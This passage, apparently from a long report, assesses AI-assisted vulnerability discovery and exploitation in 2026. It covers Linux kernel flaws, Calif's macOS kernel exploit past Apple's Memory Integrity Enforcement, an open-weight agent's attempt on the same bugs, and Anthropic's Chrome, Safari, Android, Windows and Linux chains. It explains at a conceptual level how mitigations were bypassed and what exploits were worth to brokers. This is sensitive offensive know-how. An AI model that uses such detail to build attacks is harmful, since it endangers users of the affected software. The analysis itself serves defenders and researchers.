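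*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the run's model fees at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. That includes finding the flaws, and is still less than the roughly $2,000 that Opus 4.6 needed for each Firefox exploit in March. The targets and defences were different, and neither figure includes staff time, but the cost seems likely to have fallen a lot within eight months.

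This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because nobody gave the agents a list of bugs. However, about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That fits the many duplicate reports that Linux's maintainers had complained about since spring.

Crowdfense offers $100,000 for privilege escalation on Linux, almost 80 times what each of these exploits cost OpenAI, but nobody could sell hundreds of them at that price. If one run can find 948, other people with similar models will find many of the same flaws, which makes them d'Antoine's half-days. Some probably counted as valuable before AI could find them, though only at the lower end of the price list.

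InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent Linux's developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. It is harder to say how many of the 948 exploits would work on the settings companies normally use. Mythos Preview's Linux exploit from April needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, and the collection would be considerably less valuable if its exploits had a similar requirement.

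GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Mythos Preview had 157 successes out of 898, or about 17%, but that figure is from May and applies to a two-hour limit. It is only fair to compare the two companies' scores if OpenAI used the same limit and settings.

InternetUA also gives results for RemoteExploitBench, which OpenAI built from flaws in three widely used server programs. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra refused them all when tested with the access that OpenAI gives to a broader group of security customers, so its result reflects its restrictions more than its skill.

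### Tests from outside OpenAI

Most of these results come from OpenAI itself. Mozilla's severity ratings are an outside check on the 81 Firefox flaws, but there appears to be no public independent test of GPT-6 Cyber as a whole.

The nearest test is of GPT-6 Astra, the model it is based on. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that includes real systems with no planted bugs. On the smaller, self-contained tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra averaged a 100% success rate, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of real targets. But Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

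That exception covers the targets brokers pay most for. GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at security work and might do better against these targets, but OpenAI's Firefox and Linux results don't show whether it does. The Firefox results don't include a count of complete attacks, and the Linux exploits start with access to the machine.

### Mozilla's judgement

Mozilla has seen more AI-found browser bugs than almost anyone outside the AI companies. In Firefox 150, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Two versions earlier, it had fixed most of the bugs that Opus 4.6 found. Mozilla did not at first say how severe the 271 were. Some were sandbox escapes, which Anthropic's exploit tests had left out, so Mythos Preview could find both main parts of a Firefox exploit chain. Mozilla said its own scaffold, which let the model run tests and check its findings, was central to the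 results.

Mozilla does not think future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding, as some people expect, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said, according to SecurityWeek. If he is right, AI matches experts in the first sense, by finding the same kinds of bug. It is less certain that experts would have found the particular bugs AI found in Firefox, because they had been searching its code for years and had either missed them or kept them secret.

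An episode before the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin suggests that experts sometimes do know about the flaws AI finds. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a WebAssembly flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-6 Cyber. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If the patch was the reason, several expert teams had built their attacks on the flaw the model found and considered it good enough to win with. The account comes from OpenAI, though, and the teams may have had other reasons to withdraw. Even if the patch did break their entries, the teams had also written exploits for the flaw, while OpenAI has claimed only that its model helped find it.

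## An AI-assisted kernel exploit on Apple's M5 Macs

In May 2026 Calif, the security firm that first found PHP2Shell, announced a kernel exploit that gets past Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), the mitigation that Apple introduced in September 2025. Calif's specialists built the exploit, which works on a Mac rather than an iPhone, with help from Mythos Preview. None of the exploits for Firefox, Linux and Windows had to get past MIE.

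### How MIE checks memory

When a program asks for memory, the system sets aside a block and gives the program a pointer, which holds the block's address. Under MIE, the system also gives the block a secret tag and stores a copy in a part of the pointer that the address doesn't use. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags, and the system stops the program if they differ. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how this catches two of the most common kinds of memory corruption.

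- In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its block and into the next one. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so the processor refuses the write.
- In a use-after-free, the old pointer no longer matches, because the system changes the tag when it reuses the released memory.

An attacker can't simply try tags until one works, because the first wrong guess causes a crash.

Arm, which designs the processor architecture that Apple uses, published the idea in 2019 as a way to find bugs. Apple decided the original version was too weak to stop attackers. In one mode, it reported a bad access only after a delay, which an attacker could exploit. It also did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version, released in 2022, and always uses the mode that reports bad accesses immediately.

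The tags also have to stay secret. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, but running them early can leave traces that reveal hidden data. Researchers had used such traces to work out tags on Google's Pixel phones. Apple says it designed its chips so that a tag's value cannot affect this guessing.

Checking tags slows a device down, so Apple uses them only where a faster defence isn't enough. Its software already stores different types of data on separate pages of memory, which makes it harder to use a bug in the handling of one type to damage another. But a page on iOS is 16 kilobytes, so it can hold many small blocks of the same type. The tags protect these blocks from each other. Together, the two defences cover the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

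### What Apple claimed, and what it left open

Apple's stated goal was to make spyware based on memory corruption far more expensive to build and maintain. Its attack team tried to break MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper and later on prototype chips. The team also tried to rebuild real exploit chains to work on a protected device, but could not rebuild any of them.

An attacker who loses one memory bug to a patch can usually replace it with another, as Coruna's suppliers seem to have done for more than four years. Apple found that new bugs did not make the old chains work again, because MIE blocked too many of the later steps. Calif writes that, according to Apple's research, MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including Coruna and DarkSword. This is strong evidence about old chains, although it comes from the company that sells the protection, and weaker evidence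 about chains that attackers design with MIE in mind. Apple did test some recent bugs that it thought were most likely to survive MIE, and found that the few remaining effects were too unreliable to be much use.

Apple acknowledged that some bugs can still get through, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, since the whole block has the same tag. Apple called such bugs extremely rare and expected even fewer to be usable in a complete attack.

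Calif describes its exploit as "data-only". A data-only attack changes values that the kernel's own code then acts on, rather than making the kernel run the attacker's code. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), a blog post on Apple's defences, uses the example of changing one number, from 501 to 0, in the record of which user a process belongs to. This gives an ordinary user's process full control of the machine. Pointer authentication does not block this because the attacker has not forged an address.

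MIE still checks every memory access during such an attack, but it checks only that the pointer's tag matches the memory's tag, not that the new value is correct. An attack can therefore get past MIE if it makes the kernel write a wrong value through a pointer with the right tag.

A different Calif bug, which Apple fixed in macOS 26.5 in May, shows how this could happen. Apple keeps the user records in protected memory that only one kernel function may change. According to ironPeak's reading of the patch, a length calculation in that function could overflow, letting the function write beyond the record it was supposed to change. The write would not trigger any of the protections, because the tag would match and the function had permission to write.

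### From 25 April to 1 May

Calif's exploit came together in about a week.

- **25 April.** Bruce Dang of Calif found the two bugs, with help from Mythos Preview.
- **27 April.** Dion Blazakis joined Calif.
- **1 May.** The team had a working exploit, using tools that Josh Maine had built.
- **14 May.** Calif announced the exploit, as Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) records. Earlier that week, the team had taken a printed report to Apple's headquarters, partly so that it wouldn't get lost among the many other submissions.
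- **27 July.** Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6, and Calif published how they worked.

The exploit starts from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1 and ends with full control of the computer. It worked on an M5 Mac with MIE switched on in the kernel. Calif published a video of it in May and held back the 55-page report until Apple had released a fix.

Both bugs are in code that lets a Mac use files on another computer, and exploiting either one requires the Mac to connect to a malicious server. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* explains them.

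The first, CVE-2026-64704, is in the kernel's support for SMB, a protocol for shared folders. The kernel sends the server a request and keeps a small record of it. When the reply arrives, the kernel relies on the server's label to determine the record's type. If a malicious server sends the wrong label, the kernel treats a number the attacker chose as a memory address. This is a type confusion, like the Firefox flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited.

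The second bug, CVE-2026-64699, is in the code that supports WebDAV, another way to access remote files. The kernel sets aside memory for the file's contents but doesn't clear it. If the server reports success but sends nothing, the kernel returns the whole block to the user, including whatever it held before. Together, the two bugs let an attacker read and write kernel memory.

Calif's written accounts do not explain how the exploit then got past MIE. Neither bug is an overflow or a use-after-free, the two kinds that tags catch most directly. The leaked memory might also contain old pointers with their tags, which could help an attacker supply an address that passes the check, but this is only a plausible explanation. Calif planned to present the whole exploit at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and publish the full report afterwards, but its list of Apple research does not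 appear to include that report as of 30 September.

### What the model did and what the experts did

Calif says that Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they belong to known classes. Calif writes that once the model has learned to attack one kind of problem, it can handle nearly any problem of that kind. The model also helped throughout the development of the exploit. But MIE was new, and Calif says that getting past it without human help "can be tricky", so the experts mattered most there.

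That is a weaker claim than saying the model could not have done it. Calif does not report letting Mythos Preview try alone or having the same people try without it, and it hasn't published a record of who suggested which step. As with PHP2Shell, Calif has a commercial reason to stress the value of its experts.

Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits the SMB bug to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", but credits the WebDAV leak to Dang alone. It credits Claude alongside Dang for another WebDAV bug, so the omission may be deliberate. Dang may have found the leak mostly by himself, although Calif says the model helped identify both bugs.

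Apple also credits the SMB bug to four other people or teams, including two researchers at the networking company Cisco. At least five parties reported it before the fix, so the bug was clearly not rare, and a broker who bought it would have been buying one of d'Antoine's half-days. Apple's notice describes its effect only as a crash. Some of the other finders may have seen that it could do much more, but only Calif publicly used it to take control of an MIE-protected Mac. The exploitation method was therefore probably the scarce part.

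Calif's figure of about five days leaves out a lot of preparation. The company had already been studying how AI could help build exploits that work under memory tagging. Dang and Maine also knew the SMB code, having published a study of an older flaw in the same component on 22 April, three days before Dang found the new bugs. Calif calls the discovery accidental and does not say whether that study led to it. The five days are also not comparable to the five years Apple spent on MIE, because Apple has to protect the whole system, while Calif needed to find only one way through.

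The April study is a better record of how the work was divided, because Calif published the agent's output unedited. In *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft*, Maine and Dang (2026) gave Claude a link to Apple's short notice about its latest security fixes. Claude picked out promising entries, compared the old and new versions of the software, and worked out the flaw in the SMB code. It then built a fake server that crashed an unpatched Mac. This took a few hours, without human intervention.

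Claude made one important mistake. It concluded that the flaw affected only people who had changed an obscure setting, and wrote it up as little more than a curiosity. Maine and Dang removed that setting from the test and tried a fresh machine, which crashed every time. When they asked Claude why, it found the answer in Apple's source code. An attacker only had to get someone to open a shared folder, which can take one click on a link. Maine and Dang's check took very little work, but without it the report would have badly understated the danger.

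The model's share may have grown since. Tsai (2026), in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*, quotes the summary of a forthcoming talk by Stefan Esser, the PHP researcher who joined Calif. The talk is about exclaves, which Apple isolates from the rest of the system. One bug gave the researchers a foothold on older devices, and an AI agent then kept finding more bugs until they could run code on the newest ones. It is unclear from the summary how much help the agent had in exploiting the bugs.

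### How the exploit ranks

The exploit is local, so it would be the last step in a full attack, after something else had let the attacker in. Local exploits for computers are near the lower end of the brokers' price lists.

However, the Mac and the iPhone share much of their kernel code, and Apple's security guide lists MIE for both the M5 and the iPhone's A19 processor. A method that gets past MIE on one might therefore work on the other, and it could be the part of an exploit chain that an iPhone team lacks. Supplying a scarce part of a chain is enough to meet the definition of a high-value zero-day used here.

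The two bugs are less promising, because Calif has not shown that an attacker could reach them from Safari's sandbox or from an ordinary iPhone app. A team attacking iPhones would probably need different bugs that gave it similar powers, and would then have to adapt the rest of the exploit. Calif has since worked with OpenAI on the iPhone.

Calif calls this the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with MIE, to the best of its knowledge. A private team could have built one earlier without disclosing it. The exploit doesn't contradict Apple's main finding that old exploit chains stopped working, but it makes the surviving bugs look a little less rare than Apple suggested. Calif describes its two bugs as especially powerful "though not uniquely" so, and found them less than eight months after MIE launched.

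### Kimi K3's attempt at the same bugs

When Calif published the two bugs in July, it challenged humans, AI systems and mixed teams to build their own exploit before the Black Hat talk. Dang publicly suggested that the security researcher Matt Suiche try it with his AI agent, Twinkle.

Suiche ran the agent on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026), which the agent wrote, says that models from Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused the work. Suiche's choice therefore depended on which models would do the work as well as on which was most capable.

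The agent started with Calif's explanation of both bugs, including the relevant source code, so it did not have to find them itself. Its target was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real M5 Max Mac, with macOS 26.5.2, which still had the bugs. The agent built its own malicious servers and testing tools, and worked for 43 active hours between 28 July and 5 August.

The agent gained the ability to write to kernel memory four bytes at a time, and confirmed the writes in three different ways. It could also read memory in small pieces under certain conditions. It twice switched off one of the system's checks on which programs may run, which seemed to make the machine unstable but did not give the agent full control. It also established that two obvious approaches would not work, because Apple keeps the user records in protected memory and uses pointer authentication on the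 most useful addresses.

The agent got stuck trying to locate the kernel in memory, because macOS loads it at a different random address each time the computer starts. It found the address nine times, but not reliably enough to finish the attack. The WebDAV bug would often leak useful addresses on a busy computer, but the virtual machine was doing so little that the leaked memory was usually empty.

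The agent spent two days on this problem, partly because one of its own tools overwrote useful leftover data before the agent could read it. The agent was also slow to accept that some starts would be unlucky and that it should keep restarting until it got a better one. An experienced exploit developer might have recognised that sooner, or moved to a real Mac.

The agent wrote that the remaining work required no insight beyond what it had already shown. That seems optimistic, because it had not completed the later steps and described the final one as awkward with the kind of memory write it had.

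Suiche's part was small. The post says that he acted more like a reviewer and did not steer the technical choices, but some of his comments were technical advice. He told the agent that an approach was a dead end and that it should look at the crash logs, which became one of its main sources of information.

| | Calif's exploit | Suiche's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No known bugs | Both bugs, with Calif's explanation |
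| Model | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
| People | Three named specialists, working with the model | One specialist, commenting on its progress |
| Target | M5 Mac with MIE on | Virtual machine on an M5 Max Mac |
| Time | About five days from finding the bugs | 43 active hours over about eight days |
| Result | Full control | Limited reading and writing of kernel memory |

The two results came from different models, different machines and different amounts of human help, and Suiche's post covers a single attempt, so comparing them doesn't show how much the experts contributed. A stronger model might have finished without more help, and the same agent might have done better on a real Mac.

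The attempt may not have tested MIE. According to the post, every mitigation was on, but its list includes only address randomisation, pointer authentication, the Page Protection Layer and the system's protection of its own files, not memory tagging. If the virtual machine did not check tags, the agent failed to gain full control even though it did not face the defence that Calif's experts had spent most of their effort on. Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but Suiche's site did not list it in early September.

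## Five exploit chains built by an unreleased Anthropic model

Calif's specialists worked alongside Mythos Preview throughout the M5 exploit. On 27 October 2026, in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, Anthropic described five attacks by an unreleased internal research model on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. For these attacks, by contrast, Anthropic says people did little more than write the first prompt. The attacks were lab tests, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the software's makers before publishing.

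### The Chrome chain

A malicious page in Chrome must escape two sandboxes before it can affect the rest of the computer: the internal memory sandbox of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the operating system's sandbox around the whole page process. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) explains in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that V8 creates the inner sandbox by keeping most of a page's objects in a reserved four-gigabyte region and storing many pointers as positions within it. An attacker who corrupts those objects can therefore at first reach only other data in that region.

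Anthropic's model used four flaws to get through both barriers. *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and Zero-Click Linux Exploit Chains* (Baran, 2026) describes them in order.

1. The page corrupted memory in V8, which gave the attacker control inside the engine's reserved region.
2. A second flaw got the exploit out of that region. The exploit also defeated address randomisation in the page process and took the process over, so the attacker could run code there, though still inside the outer sandbox.
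3. A flaw in CacheStorage, which websites use to keep copies of files for later, revealed the memory layout of the browser process, the more privileged part of Chrome that manages all the pages. This flaw was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.
4. A use-after-free in FedCM, Chrome's sign-in feature, let the attacker run code outside the sandbox.

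The finished exploit opened the Calculator app on a Mac running Chrome with default settings, within seconds of the page loading and without another click. Security researchers traditionally open Calculator as harmless proof that they could have started any program.

The CacheStorage flaw gave the attacker no control and would have been of little use alone. But without it, the attacker would have had to guess where things were in the browser process, and a wrong guess would probably have crashed Chrome. Someone looking for a single impressive bug might have ignored this flaw. Recognising its value required knowing what the next step would need, which is the main skill in the expert's fifth stage, combining primitives into a chain.

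The chain escapes the browser's sandbox but doesn't compromise the kernel. An attacker who used it could probably read many of the user's files. Taking over the whole Mac would require one more exploit, like the one Calif built for the M5.

### Four flaws in the chain, 62 in the reports

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reports that the Chrome exploit chain used four flaws. The number 62, which often appears next to the exploit, is the total number of Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported to Google, that received CVE numbers, and that Google had fixed by the release of Chrome 156 on 20 October. All 62 are rated high or critical, and 13 are sandbox escapes.

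Google has fixed all 13 of those escapes, so none is still a zero-day. Before that, they might have interested a buyer more than the finished chain, because a team with spare escapes can replace one that Google fixes. But a sandbox escape in a bug report isn't necessarily a working exploit, and the Calculator demonstration needed only one escape.

The ratings are much higher than those in Anthropic's November email to curl, in which the maintainers found five low-severity vulnerabilities among 45 claims. The comparison makes the Chrome search look better than it should, because the 62 include only reports that ended in a CVE, while the 45 include reports that the maintainers rejected. Chrome is also a far larger program and has more ways in for an attacker. Still, 62 serious flaws is a lot for a browser that Google and outside researchers have tested heavily.

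### Linux, Safari, Android and Windows

The Linux attack gives the most control. It works on servers that accept multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes at once, such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network. The attacker needs no login, and nobody on the server's side has to do anything. According to Baran, the exploit uses the same race condition twice, first to leak an address that shows where the kernel is in memory, and then to replace the address of a function that the kernel is about to call. The server then runs the attacker's command with full privileges.

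If the exploit loses the race, the connection attempt fails but the server keeps running, so the attacker can try again. In Anthropic's test, the leak took 48 minutes and the takeover another five. This exploit is a clear advance since April, when Mythos Preview had scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times without producing a working remote exploit. The improvement may have come from a better model, a better search or both.

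In Safari, the model broke the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. It began with a use-after-free bug in the JavaScript engine and bypassed Gigacage, a defence that keeps certain kinds of data apart in memory. It then used a flaw in the communication channel between the sandboxed page process and other processes to read the user's browsing history, cookies and login sessions from the disk. A malicious page could have read the email or bank account of any signed-in user.

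The Safari exploit never ran the attacker's own code, so the model probably didn't have to bypass pointer authentication. Like the sandbox escape in FORCEDENTRY, it suggests that an attacker can sometimes get what they want without defeating every mitigation. Apple confirmed Anthropic's report on the day it arrived and fixed the problem in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, released on 29 June.

In the Android attack, which requires physical access to the phone, the model copied photos and other data from a locked Google Pixel 9 over a USB cable. Three flaws let it bypass the block on USB data, the approval normally required to pair the phone with a computer, and a six-digit code check. The software then sent the files through a fallback route, despite a built-in prohibition.

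These sound like logic flaws, which the April search was weakest at finding, so the Android attack is some evidence that Anthropic's models can now find more than memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December, compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

The Windows attack crashes its target but gives the attacker no control over it. A few packets force a server that uses HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, to restart, and an attacker can keep it offline by continuing to send them. Baran reports that Anthropic believes several million such servers face the internet. The model found the flaw by analysing a compiled Windows file with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from compiled programs. That is better evidence about the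 search for iPhone bugs than Anthropic's earlier Windows tests, which started from patches.

The term "chain" does not fit all five attacks equally well. The Chrome, Safari and Android attacks each combine different flaws, but the Linux exploit uses one flaw twice, and the Windows attack appears to use a single flaw once.

### Ranking the five by value

The table ranks the attacks by what a buyer would probably have paid while the flaws were still secret.

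| Target | What the attacker gets | What the attack requires | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Code running outside the browser's sandbox | The victim opens a page | Chrome 156, 20 October |
| Linux server | Full control over the network | The server accepts multipath TCP | 15 October |
| Safari | Data from other sites where the user is signed in | The victim opens a page | iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, 29 June |
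| Locked Pixel 9 | Photos and other data | The attacker has the phone and a USB connection | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
| Windows server | A crash that the attacker can repeat | The server answers HTTP/3 requests | April |

Chrome comes first because it has a huge number of users and exploits for it have a published price. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome. Google pays less, as software makers usually do, and recently paid $250,000 for a chain that got through the same two barriers.

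The Linux exploit might deserve first place. It is the only one of the five that gives full control without any action by a victim, and an attacker who found it before the fix could have used it against many machines. The number is hard to estimate because it depends on how common multipath TCP is on servers that matter to a buyer. However, the exploit is slow. Nearly an hour of failed connections could attract attention on a carefully monitored network, though many networks aren't monitored that closely.

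Apple pays up to $300,000 for control outside Safari's sandbox. The Safari attack probably wouldn't qualify for that reward, since it only reads data. It would still be useful to a spy, because email and login sessions are a large part of what spyware collects.

The Android attack requires physical access to the phone, but police forces and thieves often have that access to locked phones. The Windows flaw ranks last because, like the OpenBSD flaw, it only crashes the machine, although it could have caused more disruption than any of the others.

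By the definition used here, the Chrome chain was a high-value zero-day attack, and the Linux exploit probably was too. None of the five takes control of an iPhone's kernel, which is what buyers pay the most for.

### Why a chain needs reliable links

If one link in a chain fails, the whole attack usually fails. If each link succeeds independently with probability *q*, a chain of *k* links succeeds with probability *q*^*k*.

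Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox bugs into working exploits in roughly 1% of its attempts. Mythos Preview's rate on the same bugs was 72.4%, Tom's Hardware reported. If those rates applied to every link in a four-link chain, Opus 4.6 would complete the chain about once in 100 million attempts, and Mythos Preview about 27% of the time. A 72-fold increase in the success rate for each link would therefore raise the rate for the whole chain about 27 million-fold.

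| Success rate per link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 72% | 52% | 27% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

This helps explain why chains might appear suddenly after a long period in which models could find bugs but not combine them. It also shows why a buyer's standards are hard to meet. For a four-link exploit to work 90% of the time, each link has to work more than 97% of the time.

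The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the links are independent and uses rates from a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine without a sandbox. In a real chain, one link often affects the next. For example, the CacheStorage leak was used to make the FedCM exploit more likely to work. Links can also interfere with each other, for instance if one leaves memory in a state that the next can't use.

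An attacker who can retry a link in an exploit chain has much better odds, just as repeated runs improve the odds of finding a rare bug. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The Linux exploit can be retried because a lost race does no damage. Someone attacking a phone usually can't make 300 attempts, since a failure may crash the phone and leave evidence.

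Spare flaws of the right kind similarly make it easier to build a valuable exploit chain. If a model had a 10% chance of turning any given sandbox escape into a working exploit, 13 escapes would give it a 75% chance of succeeding with at least one.

### Whether only a few specialist teams could do this

Anthropic says that finding several flaws and combining them into a working exploit has until now been the work of a few specialist teams, according to The Hacker News. Judging by Triangulation and FORCEDENTRY, that seems right for most of the past decade. Dolan-Gavitt, who works for the AI security-testing company XBOW, estimates that before language models, a full Chrome chain took a four-person team six to nine months.

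But "until now" was slightly out of date by October 2026, because XBOW had described a full Chrome chain two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. XBOW built the chain in six days in August using GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Calif and Wiz had used on PHP. The chain needed only three flaws. The first gave the attacker read and write access throughout V8's reserved region, the second allowed one write outside it, and the third let the attacker run code in Chrome's crash handler, which has no sandbox.

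XBOW estimates that the model fees were about $40,000. Google paid $250,000 for the result, the first reward of that size under rules it introduced in April. XBOW probably made a profit on those six days even after paying several researchers well, although an earlier submission had taken it two months. The reward also means that Google, which had no reason to favor XBOW, accepted the chain as a full one, so the public evidence for XBOW's chain is better than the evidence for Anthropic's.

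Calif has built a Chrome chain with AI too. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how Claude and OpenAI's Codex handled one of the most delicate parts of browser exploitation, arranging memory so that the attacker's data ends up where a freed object used to be. Calif's researchers gave the models very little guidance with this step beyond saying how reliable the result had to be.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and doesn't specialise in exploits, tried Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. VPNCentral's *Cloudflare says Anthropic’s Mythos Preview can build working exploit chains* reports that earlier models could often explain why a piece of code looked dangerous but failed to finish the exploit, while Mythos Preview could assemble chains from smaller primitives. This account is second-hand, and Cloudflare had access to the model as a partner of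 Anthropic. Still, the report is consistent with what Cheng and colleagues had written in May, that the model's ability to combine primitives into complete attacks worried them more than its ability to find complex bugs.

XBOW and Calif are specialist teams, so their chains show that AI makes experts much faster, but not that a person without such expertise could do the same. Anthropic's five attacks would be evidence that such a person could, if the model needed as little help as the company says.

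### How much people helped

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic says the work required only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but does not specify what people did at each step. Somebody presumably chose Chrome, Android and the other targets, prepared the test machines and decided which results to publish, though these may have been small jobs. It also matters whether anyone told the model which part of Chrome to search, suggested combining two flaws, or restarted it when it got stuck.

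XBOW gave a more useful account of its own work, which it divided into five parallel efforts: searching broadly for bugs, attacking V8, escaping V8's memory sandbox, escaping the page process, and joining the parts. AI agents searched the code, tested ideas and built the exploits. People chose the targets, supplied background, questioned the results, redirected searches and decided which parts to combine. They also prepared backup routes and kept the parts separate enough to replace one without rebuilding the others.

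The people at XBOW therefore did most of the expert's first stage, choosing where to look, and made the main decisions in the last stage. Anthropic's model did something XBOW's agents did not if it did all this work by itself, but the two projects may be much alike if Anthropic's researchers made similar decisions and considered them routine.

A little human help can be decisive. Calif left Claude alone to adapt an exploit from V8's bare test program to the full Chrome browser. The browser lacked a function the exploit relied on, and Claude tried many strategies without finding a substitute. A researcher then gave it a four-word hint, and it solved the problem immediately. Measured by time, the researcher's contribution was only a few seconds, but it isn't clear that Claude would ever have finished without it, and a beginner would not have known what to type.

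Google's Chrome release notes offer weak evidence of how people and the model divided the work. They credit several fixes to "Xinyang Ge (Anthropic), assisted by Claude", which suggests that the model had the supporting role, but the wording may only reflect the usual practice of crediting a person. A log of everything that people typed during each successful run would mostly settle the question.

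### What the public records confirm

The records are strongest for Chrome. Google has published the fixes and credits Anthropic and Claude for some of them. The credits in the Chrome 156 notes cover only part of the 62, but Google may have fixed some of the others in earlier versions, so the missing credits are not necessarily a contradiction. Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes.

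There is less public evidence for the other three targets. The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix. The official entry for the Windows flaw, CVE-2026-33096, doesn't name a finder. Baran points out that the entry places the flaw in a driver called HTTP.sys, while Anthropic describes a flaw in the kernel's code for QUIC, the protocol that carries HTTP/3. HTTP.sys handles web requests on Windows, so the two descriptions could refer to the same problem. But Microsoft fixed the flaw in April, six months before Anthropic described it as part of the past few months' work. Anthropic may have been using the model for longer than that phrase suggests.

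The Linux record has a similar gap. Anthropic links the attack to CVE-2026-98432, which the security company Tenable rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Tenable's entry describes a use-after-free in ordinary TCP and does not mention multipath TCP. Multipath TCP is built on ordinary TCP, so a fix to one could easily protect the other, but Anthropic is the only source for the link between the attack and this CVE.

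A patch is also weaker evidence than a working exploit. It shows that the maker accepted that there was a flaw, but not that anyone combined it with three others or that a model did so without much help. Writing in the Czech technology press, Krčmář notes in *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* that the results come from Anthropic alone, that the model isn't publicly available, and that nobody has demonstrated an independent replication.

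Even so, outsiders can check much more of this than of the exploits for unnamed browsers that Anthropic announced in April, because this time the company named the products and anyone can look up fixes for most of them. The bugs were very probably real, and the earlier work by XBOW and Calif makes the exploits believable. The claim that the model worked almost alone has the least support.

### Lessons for defenders

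Anthropic attributes the large number of finds to running many scanning agents in parallel and checking each result through a standard process. The OpenBSD search used much the same approach, so the October results don't seem to depend on a new method. That makes it more likely that other companies with similar models could repeat the results.

Human review is now the slowest part of the process. By early October, Anthropic's models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities over six months, and reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). If the roughly 23,000 unchecked candidates include flaws like the one in CacheStorage, reviewers who look at each report separately may miss how those flaws could be used in an exploit chain.

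Anthropic advises developers to scan new code before they merge it into a product, and has released a plug-in to do this. Scanning at that stage would stop some flaws from reaching users and avoid the long wait for people to install a fix. For example, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found with an internal research model in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The project has a patch, but it could take months to reach the machines in use.

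No outside specialist seems to have published a detailed assessment of the five attacks. The nearest thing is a remark by the vulnerability researcher Halvar Flake about a different Anthropic project, which the company had published a week earlier. In that project, Claude examined 25 open-source programs and flagged 493 issues, to reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. Flake said that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*. In the Linux attack, for example, an administrator who had switched off multipath TCP because nobody used it would have been safe from the exploit without knowing that the flaw existed.

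## What AI has found in the iPhone's software

None of Anthropic's five attacks gave control of an iPhone, the target that brokers pay the most for. AI tools have found flaws in the iPhone's software since at least 2025, and in October 2026 specialists who used AI took over a current iPhone by having its user open a PDF. But there appears to be no public case of an AI system building a complete iPhone takeover by itself, or of a zero-click iPhone attack built mainly by AI.

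### Nine flaws in WebKit

The early finds were in WebKit, the engine that draws web pages in Safari. Apple requires every browser on iOS to use it, so a WebKit flaw can affect almost anyone who browses the web on an iPhone, according to Expert Insights' *Apple Ships WebKit Fixes Early*.

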